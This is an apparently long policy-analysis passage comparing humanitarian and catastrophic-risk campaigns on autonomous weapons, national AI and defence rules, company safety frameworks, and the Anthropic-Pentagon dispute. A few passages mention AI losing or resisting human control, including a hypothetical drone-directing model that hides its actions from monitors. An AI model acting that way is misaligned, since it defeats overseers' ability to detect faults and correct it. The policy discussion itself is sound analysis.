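| Danger stressed | Harm to civilians, loss of dignity, use in peacetime | Killing of civilians, spread to "bad actors", mass attacks |
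| Related aims | Norms against digital dehumanisation | Limits on the development of superhuman AI, sought in separate campaigns |

One treaty could cover the first three rows but not the last. Neither group has made its support for a weapons treaty conditional on the other's wider aims, which is probably why the partnership has lasted.

After the Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, the two groups issued separate reactions on the same day. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark said that autonomous weapons were already killing innocent civilians and "proliferating to bad actors". His statement did not mention superhuman AI and, except perhaps for the phrase "bad actors", could have come from a humanitarian group. The week before, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous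 Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure in Geneva would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots defined the problem a little more broadly. In the statement that Løvold quotes, she complained of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", a phrase that may cover decision-support systems. Many of the campaign's examples of present harm involve such systems, so a treaty that met FLI's demand might leave out much of what troubles the campaign most.

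FLI went further on where to negotiate, and had support from people with long experience of humanitarian disarmament. Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which sounds like the UN General Assembly. Paul Hannon, a veteran of the campaign against landmines, took a similar view in a comment on Løvold's report, writing that the remaining paths to a treaty "do not lead through the CCW".

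Both groups may be making a mistake that Blanchard criticises in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a "ban or bust" attitude that treats a binding treaty as the only success worth having. He and a colleague at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that policymakers are weighing many options. Some prefer small steps, such as political declarations or guidance on existing law, and some want rules to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. Blanchard does not claim that this variety makes agreement easier. States may have more in common than they realise, or they may find it harder to settle on anything.

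His criticism applies to both the humanitarian and the catastrophic-risk campaigners. If he is right, their agreement on a binding treaty strengthens the demand for one but also makes it harder for either group to welcome anything weaker. They have some excuse in the record of voluntary texts, since few states signed the latest one in A Coruña.

### Who pays

An alliance or a rivalry would be easiest to prove from funding, and the joint events prove neither. At the New York forum, FLI gave its name and some staff time to the same cause as the ICRC. FLI's account does not list what each sponsor paid, and sharing an event's costs would still differ from funding another group's work. A grant from FLI to Stop Killer Robots or one of its members for treaty work would show that catastrophic-risk money was reaching the humanitarian side.

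The groups are less likely to compete directly for money because their main sources of income differ. The ICRC gets most of its money from governments. Human Rights Watch refuses government money and relies on private donors. FLI owes most of its wealth to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth several hundred million dollars, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Buterin's gift to FLI is unlikely to lead a government to cut its contribution to the ICRC. Human Rights Watch is more exposed, because a private donor alarmed by the risk of human extinction could give to a group like FLI instead.

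Effective altruists might have been another source of money for the weapons campaign, but FLI wrote its 2020 essay because it thought many of them doubted the cause's importance. Those doubts would have limited how much the campaign could gain from the growth of catastrophic-risk funding, and also how much it could lose, since donors who had never supported it had no support to withdraw.

### The red-lines call and the superintelligence statement

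The catastrophic-risk side issued two public appeals in the autumn of 2025. One, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN on 22 September. Its organisers were a French AI safety centre, a policy group called The Future Society, and the centre at Berkeley that Russell founded. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed it.

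The call did not specify the red lines, but its organisers gave examples. These included bans on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability, on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, on AI that copies itself without permission, and on AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction. The first example is the humanitarian side's demand, in its own words, in a catastrophic-risk document. But it is only an example, so a government could accept the call and leave such weapons off its list of red lines.

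The deadline was also familiar, since Guterres and the ICRC's president had asked in 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. That date is now out of reach because the Geneva talks run until 2028. Less than a month after Ressa's announcement, Stop Killer Robots said in its October 2025 statement that "legal red lines have never been more urgent". Diplomats and humanitarian groups had long used the term "red lines" for weapons, so the statement need not have been a reply to the call.

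FLI published the second appeal on 22 October, five days after that statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The dangers it listed ranged from lost jobs and liberties to national security risks and extinction. It did not mention autonomous weapons or the laws of war. FLI was campaigning on weapons at the same time and could have included them, but every extra demand would have given some potential signatory a reason to refuse.

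A humanitarian organisation's absence from either list would be poor evidence that it objected. The superintelligence statement was signed by individuals, so a coalition like Stop Killer Robots would not appear on it whatever its members thought. A coalition may also lack a mandate to speak on frontier models, and the ICRC seldom joins other people's petitions. Stop Killer Robots was not among the ten sponsors of the New York forum either, even though it fully shared the forum's demands.

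Signing the same statement is also weak evidence of an alliance. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement, but they are not political allies. The signature of Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, is better evidence of a link between the causes, because she had chaired The Elders, which later sponsored the weapons forum with FLI. Russell, who also signed, narrated *Slaughterbots*. A few well-connected people link the causes, much as a few authors link AI safety and AI ethics research.

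### Killer robots, race and "digital dehumanisation"

Critics were accusing humanitarian campaigners of bringing science fiction into the debate on weapons before FLI became involved, although the fear of superhuman AI often gets the blame. Shortly before the campaign's public launch in 2013, Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify complex issues, and that the "killer robots" meme was central to its work. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, summarised the wider charge as manipulating the public with "robo-apocalyptic metaphors". The post defended the campaigners but conceded that they simplify in press releases. The humanitarian side had therefore already given itself a frightening name by the time FLI made its film, which was also frightening.

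Russell wanted *Slaughterbots* to replace the killer android of the *Terminator* films with something more realistic. In one respect it did, because its drones only carry out human orders. But FLI still uses the film's title for real weapons, as Tegmark did in 2026 when he said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". In the film, the name refers to a swarm that could empty a city, so a sceptical diplomat can answer that no such swarm exists and avoid discussing the weapons already in use.

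Stop Killer Robots has developed themes that barely appear in FLI's weapons statements. The website menu accompanying the campaign's *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* lists race, gender, youth, technology workers and digital dehumanisation among its issues, but nothing on extinction or superintelligence. The campaign uses "digital dehumanisation" to mean technology that devalues people by treating them as data to process. An autonomous weapon is the extreme case, but the same objection applies to software that sorts people at a border.

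These themes bring the campaign closer to researchers of biased algorithms, the people most likely to complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. They are also in tension with the message of *Slaughterbots*. The argument from race is that a weapon may misidentify people, and misidentify some groups more often than others, whereas the film's drones are frightening because they identify people perfectly. Both dangers can be real, but better facial recognition would reduce the first and increase the second.

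The argument from dehumanisation avoids this problem because it does not depend on the weapon making mistakes. A weapon that sorts people by face, age or clothing treats them as data even when it sorts them correctly. FLI's fear of mass killing does not depend on mistakes either, so dehumanisation is the easiest of the campaign's newer themes for the two groups to share.

### The Pope's encyclical

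The Holy See called for a ban on autonomous weapons in May 2014, the fourth state to do so. On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. It deals with AI in general, but its sharpest passages are about war. Owuamanam reports that the Pope argued that handing decisions about force to machines undermines the basis for justifying any war, and that the Church must rethink its just war tradition. The Pope wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from armed competition and return it to human purposes.

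Much of the document would also please people who fear catastrophe. Geo News (2026) reports that the document urged governments to slow AI development and regulate it closely. At the launch, the Pope said that some autonomous weapons had advanced "practically beyond any human reach to govern them", which is close to the language of loss of control, although he was speaking of weapons. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part alongside senior church officials, which CBS News considered one of the event's more striking features. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, had already signed FLI's superintelligence statement.

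The Church can make both kinds of argument because its objection starts from the human person, not from a type of weapon or model. Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training, makes the humanitarian one by comparing autonomous weapons to poison, which he says the law forbids because its users cannot predict or contain whom it kills. The comparison fits unpredictable weapons better than accurate ones. For accurate weapons, he relies instead on conscience, arguing that a person may have approved the launch but no one "holds that death in conscience" at the moment it happens.

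The encyclical is less comfortable for AI safety researchers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to Owuamanam, it rejects the assumption that aligning AI with human values is enough and raises the question of whose values those would be, since a morality settled by a few people is not yet shared. Owuamanam would draw on African traditions such as Ubuntu, which hold that relationships make someone a person. He applies the same test to a weapon that targets people and to a database that registers refugees.

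A safety researcher could answer that the question of whose values an AI system should follow comes second, because it makes no practical difference until developers can make a powerful system reliably follow anyone's values. Owuamanam worries that if a handful of companies solve the technical problem before that question is settled, they will be able to choose the values, and the communities he works with in Nigeria will have had no part in the choice.

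## National policy documents

Governments, not campaigners, decide which ministry writes the rules and whom they bind. If concern about frontier AI had displaced the laws of war, defence papers should have become weaker or vaguer on those laws after 2023, when governments began to write about loss of control. These papers are evidence of stated priorities but not of conduct, such as whether commanders obey a directive to follow the law of war.

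The table compares the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union (EU) and China with Austria, the main sponsor of the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons.

| | Weapons and IHL | Loss of control over advanced AI | Both in one document? | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Annex to a 2022 defence policy paper | Remit of the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 | Mostly separate | The armed forces, as policy; companies agree voluntarily to tests |
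| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | White House accord of September 2026, in general terms | Partly, in a June 2026 memorandum | Defense Department staff, by directive; companies, only by promise |
| European Union | AI Act exempts military uses; a 2021 funding rule covers some weapons | AI Act (2024) and Code of Practice (2025) | No | Companies that sell the most capable models |
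| China | Position papers of 2021 and 2022 | Safety framework of 2024, revised in 2025 | Partly, in the 2022 paper | Nobody, under these papers |
| Austria | 2023 paper seeking prohibitions | EU law | No | Companies, through EU law |

### Rules for weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012, a month after seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to limit failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", and that such failures could result from human error, faulty code or enemy cyberattacks, among other causes. An unintended engagement is a loss of control in the weapons sense, a strike that no commander meant to make. A frontier model that deceived its developers might also cause such a strike, but the directive would cover the model only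 as part of a weapon.

The Department of Defense's current *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the department's own bodies, including the military services and combatant commands. It does not ban autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

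Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its policy on autonomous weapons in June 2022, in an annex to a paper accompanying its defence AI strategy. It called weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". British members of Stop Killer Robots responded in Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*. They welcomed the admission that some weapons would be unacceptable, but complained that the phrase "could mean almost anything". The policy does not discuss how long or over how large an area a weapon may operate, or whether it may target people. Those are the main limits in the treaty the ICRC wants.

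In a 2021 position paper on military AI, presented to the CCW's parties, China asked countries to ensure that new weapons comply with IHL and stay under human control, and to try to reduce civilian casualties. It also asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for nearly the opposite, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as Bruun and colleagues report. But China's paper appealed to other governments and gave China's own army no new duties.

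Austria went furthest. Klare describes a 2023 paper in which it sought to prohibit weapons that are not under effective human control at all times and that attack people in a way that violates their dignity. If a commander launched a loitering munition against enemy soldiers and then lost radio contact with it, the weapon might well be illegal under the Austrian wording, but it could be lawful under the American directive if testing and the commander's judgment were good enough. Austria's paper was a negotiating position, so it was not binding either.

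### Definitions built around future machines

Until 2022, Britain counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher level command intent". No existing weapon could do that, so the government could oppose autonomous weapons without giving up anything it had or was about to buy. The advocacy group Article 36 called this definition "sci-fi-esque" and argued that it drew attention away from weapons "on the brink of production". This is a clearer complaint about distraction than any that humanitarian groups made about the Bletchley summit, because the focus on advanced machines was part of the weapons policy itself.

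China's definition raises the same problem. Its 2022 paper in Geneva listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, a drone that its operator can recall is acceptable, and so is one that never learns. The definition would then cover almost no weapon in service. The last characteristic is close to what catastrophic-risk advocates fear from frontier AI, so the paper combines the two subjects, but in a way that narrows the humanitarian rule.

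Catastrophic-risk campaigners can't fairly be blamed for either definition. Britain had used its version since 2011, three years before FLI was founded, and China had proposed its five characteristics by 2018. FLI has also called for a ban on weapons that target people, however simple they are. More likely, both governments wanted to keep their options open. Still, the two definitions show how fear of advanced AI could weaken a weapons rule without taking time or money from it, since a government need only condemn a machine that nobody has built.

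Some American analysts want to widen the definition instead. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande observe that officials still apply Directive 3000.09 mainly to drones and munitions. The directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and software that commands hundreds of drones may soon meet it. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat that software as a weapon in its own right. A frontier model that assigned targets without human approval would then come under the weapons rules, and testers would have to examine the model as well as the drones.

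Bondar and Mande want this change so that the United States can fight better with autonomous systems. They argue that Russia is already learning from its use of such systems in Ukraine and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They also argue for machines on humane grounds. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, and a drone would have needed no rescue. This argument concerns the safety of soldiers, though, and drones may still kill civilians.

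Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller change, warning that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous mistakes when armies deploy the weapons. Precise terms would help humanitarian lawyers more than a broad new category that officials could interpret as they liked.

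### Duties for companies that build frontier models

Britain's science ministry announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its statement, published as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), gave the Institute a remit covering risks from bias and misinformation to "the potential for loss of control". The statement did not mention autonomous weapons or the laws of war. Companies said they would let the Institute test models before release, which the ministry described as a commitment, not a legal duty.

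In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Institute's focus thus shifted from some present harms toward severe risks, much as critics of the extinction debate had feared. The change did not affect the laws of war, which had never been part of its remit.

The EU went further by giving companies legal duties. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission can fine those that do not. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that refuse to sign it are still bound by the Act. Bruun and colleagues list the four risks that developers who follow the Code must assess by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation;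 and loss of control. By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese company had signed.

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advised companies to consider a possible government access period of up to 30 days when planning releases. In September a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to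 publish the framework, which was still confidential, so outsiders could hardly judge which dangers it covered.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page text that asks for four layers of checks, some of them by outside evaluators and an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding", so the government cannot legally enforce it, though the accord leaves room for later laws or regulations. Basu mentions no commitments about weapons or military customers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

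In December the six companies agreed on a set of dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because none of the agreed dates is a deadline for finishing the audit.

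The accord's name is also easy to misread, because "super intelligence" there means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump has told federal agencies to use the term in place of "AI". A researcher who counted mentions of superintelligence in future American documents might wrongly conclude that a paper on drones or tax software was about superhuman machines.

China's main text on loss of control is its AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The first version warned that AI might one day become uncontrollable, and the revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is instead mostly about cooperation between states, especially with countries outside the Global North, according to Bruun and colleagues. China also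 proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization and, with Zambia, hosted meetings on helping other countries build their AI capabilities. The technical standards China is using to implement its national rules mostly cover privacy, data security, labels for AI-generated content and illegal material, and neither humanitarian law nor catastrophic risk is central to them.

### The military exemption in EU law

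The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble justifies this partly on the grounds that public international law, which includes the laws of war, is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. As a result, a company has a legal duty to study whether its model might escape human control, but no duty under the Act to study whether an army's targeting software can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

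The EU's treaties explain the AI Act's military exemption better than a rivalry between catastrophic risk and humanitarian law does. The treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments guard that power closely. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already left out systems for exclusively military use. It came more than a year before ChatGPT and contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules later, so the rules could not have caused the exemption.

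The EU has one rule on autonomous weapons. The regulation that created the European Defence Fund in 2021 bars grants for developing lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to strike people. It uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which the NGO Article 36 introduced into the Geneva debate. The rule is stronger than a declaration because an applicant can lose funding, but a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

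EU funding now spans civilian and military AI. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 includes defence among 11 priority sectors and promises to speed up the development of AI for situational awareness and for command and control. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's traditional separation of civilian and military AI. The strategy makes military AI part of the EU's industrial policy, but military AI remains outside the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, after lobbying that some commentators attributed to the United States and companies.

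As an EU member state, Austria is subject to the EU's AI rules. Its diplomats can campaign for a weapons treaty while the EU's AI Office supervises frontier models, so a small country does not need to build expertise in both.

### "Controllable" AI in American defence policy

Of the American documents, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closest to joining the two subjects. Trump signed it on 5 June, three days after the order on frontier models. It requires national security agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and directs agencies to prioritise research on controllability. These provisions resemble what a researcher worried about loss of control might write.

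The memorandum covers civilians in less detail. It predicts that AI will enable precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians", and it requires systems to comply with applicable laws, but it does not name the law of war, which binds American forces regardless. Its section on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans. For people in a war zone abroad, it relies on the general phrase "applicable laws".

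One clause of the memorandum could bring the government into conflict with developers over who controls a model. It requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The developer of a model that helps direct drones might discover that the model sometimes hides its actions from the people monitoring it. Many catastrophic-risk advocates would want the developer to be able to shut the model down at once. Under the memorandum, the government would make that decision. Commanders have good reason to insist on this, since a supplier who switched off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed. But the safety of this arrangement depends on the government's own ability to notice the fault.

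The memorandum also replaced a Biden-era one on the same subject and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from "cautious governance first" to rapid adoption. The shift had begun earlier. The AI Action Plan told the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises the plan's main message as a warning that regulation must not stifle innovation, although the plan also covers AI's risks to national security. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda that together set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. One of them, a strategy, used the vocabulary of AI safety to argue against delay, saying that moving too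 slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the revision it ordered. Gallego (2026) feared that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He opened with the risks to American servicemembers, allies and partners rather than to foreign civilians or humanity. The memorandum likewise justifies its clause on suppliers by the need to protect American troops. An appeal to soldiers' safety may persuade a defence ministry when an appeal to humanitarian law or catastrophic risk fails. It also supports some of the same rules, since a weapon that mistakes a civilian truck for a military one may also mistake a friendly truck for an enemy one.

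The Senate Armed Services Committee offered a more detailed approach that month in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft, which the committee's Republican majority accepted although it largely followed a Democratic bill, would require that:

- human operators can supervise a system, intervene and terminate its operation;
- the system has a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- it keeps records of how it selected targets;
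- it complies with the law of armed conflict.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Target records would help a military court find out who was responsible for a strike, and a list of unintended behaviour would help researchers notice early signs that a model was resisting control, so neither group had to accept the other's reasons. The draft also forbids AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

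But the Arms Control Association notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The committee evidently regarded controls as a condition for using autonomous weapons widely. Campaigners who want to prohibit weapons that target people would get very little from the draft.

### Money and staff

Pentagon spending plans put military adoption of AI far ahead of both humanitarian law and catastrophic risk. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set up by the Pentagon in late 2025, began with $225 million. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for the 2027 fiscal year, 240 times as much. By comparison, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American AI safety institute in 2024, and Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its own institute. Thousands of drones naturally cost more than a team of researchers.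 But even if the whole $10 million had been diverted from lawyers who review weapons, it would have been less than one five-thousandth of the $54 billion request.

The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that tests whether American weapons work as expected, according to the Arms Control Association. The request came as the Senate committee wanted to give the office more to check. Humanitarian lawyers need its tests to know whether a weapon can tell civilians from combatants, and AI safety researchers need them to know how a model behaves under attack. The cut would hurt both causes, and nothing suggests that the money would go to either.

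The Pentagon is also assigning people to a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an internal memo that gives the command's mission as quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". The quoted mission mentions neither the law of war nor control of advanced AI. A mission statement need not repeat legal duties that already apply, but officers learn from it what their superiors will judge them on.

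The British science ministry's 2023 statement gave no funding figure for its new institute, but it listed about £330 million in public, philanthropic and partner money for life sciences, the Biobank, AI skills and development abroad. If catastrophic risk competed with another cause for the ministry's money, that cause was more likely medical research than humanitarian law.

### Whether one ministry's work cost the other cause anything

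All four large powers took their positions on weapons before they wrote their main documents on frontier AI. The Pentagon's directive dates from 2012 and China's five characteristics from 2018, the Commission drafted its military exemption in 2021, and Britain published its annex in 2022. Britain refused to support a new treaty both before and after it founded the Institute. This timing fits the view that the two causes developed separately much better than the view that frontier AI crowded out weapons. Officials might have improved the weapons rules after 2023 if frontier AI had not occupied them, but the American changes since then have an obvious cause, which is the wish to adopt military AI faster.

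The case for separation is weaker in Washington, where some of the same officials deal with both subjects. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies. Emil Michael, who took charge of research and engineering at the Pentagon in 2025, is one of its vice chairs. The companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the Pentagon's planners are due to consult Congress about powers for the new command by the same date. A small group of senior officials could neglect one task for the other. In Britain the renamed Institute works with the defence ministry's laboratory on the risks of frontier AI, so technical staff could face a similar choice.

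Separate rules can also leave a gap between them. A European army might buy a commercial model and adapt it to rank targets for officers to approve. The developer would have assessed the original model for loss of control, as the AI Act requires, but the Act does not cover the army's version because it is exclusively military. A legal review of new weapons may not cover it either, because the software only proposes targets. Nobody would then have a clear duty to check whether the adapted model still behaves as the original did in tests, or whether it mistakes civilians for fighters. Defence ministries may well check anyway, since an unreliable model endangers their own troops, but a civilian harmed by the software could not easily find out whether they had.

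## AI companies' safety rules and military contracts

Where the law doesn't restrict models adapted for military use, much depends on the rules AI companies set for themselves. A company's safety framework lists the dangers it tests its models for, and its usage policy lists what customers may not do with the models. The frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risk, while weapons and surveillance appear mainly in the usage policies.

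### What the companies test for and what they forbid

A safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might test whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. If it does, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The table lists the dangers covered by three companies' frameworks in 2025 and the main changes to the companies' military rules since 2024.

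| Company | Dangers in its safety framework (2025) | Military rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that can do AI research | By January 2026, let the Pentagon use its models for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but kept one on developing or using weapons |
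| Google | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; AI that resists human control | Dropped a promise in February 2025 not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms |

All three frameworks cover AI that does AI research, because such a system might improve faster than people could supervise it. None of them includes a test of whether a model can tell civilians from combatants.

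OpenAI and Google relaxed their military rules while AI companies were making their safety frameworks more detailed. They had a commercial reason to do so, though the timing could also suggest that attention to catastrophic risk crowded out humanitarian law. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

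A usage policy is also hard to enforce once a model is on a military network. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon as purely contractual. The company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it has delivered. If an officer broke the rules, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak or a news report.

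### The critique by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker

Most versions of the distraction argument concern harms such as biased algorithms, but Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) apply it to war in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that discussion of how AI might help someone build weapons of mass destruction has "occluded a much-needed conversation" about its present military uses in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They consider these uses the "most grounded in actual deployments" that put civilian lives at stake.

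Khlaaf and her colleagues point to the personal information in commercial models. Companies cannot reliably stop that information from helping someone identify and track people, so an adversary could use a widely available model for targeting. A commercial model might therefore spread a military capability, which is the risk that safety frameworks address in the case of biological weapons. The researchers also argue that armies that adopt these models give attackers new ways into their systems. They conclude that governments may have to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

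Later events support their claim about present use. The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude, through a system called Maven, to analyse intelligence, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the contracts show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing.

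It is harder to show that fear of biological weapons caused the neglect, because companies that want defence contracts have their own reasons not to publish tests of how their models choose targets. The word "hypothetical" also fits less well now that several developers have added safeguards against biological misuse.

Companies can assess both risks before they deliver a model. A team that tests whether a model helps with a pathogen does not prevent another team from testing how often it mislabels vehicles in drone footage. The two teams might compete for money, but these companies could afford both. Assessment is harder after delivery, because a company that cannot see the prompts cannot count the model's mistakes. Testing also does not answer the objection about personal data, since a model that finds people accurately would pass a test of accuracy.

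### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic was an unlikely company for the Pentagon to call a security threat. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

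In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy then required that clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The sequence below comes mainly from Lin's order and from the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

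| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using two different laws |
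| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the measures before her were unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

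The government's conduct was inconsistent. On 24 February Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

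The break came hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

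### The reasons each side gave

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer with a few minutes to stop a missile could reasonably object to that. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage limits.

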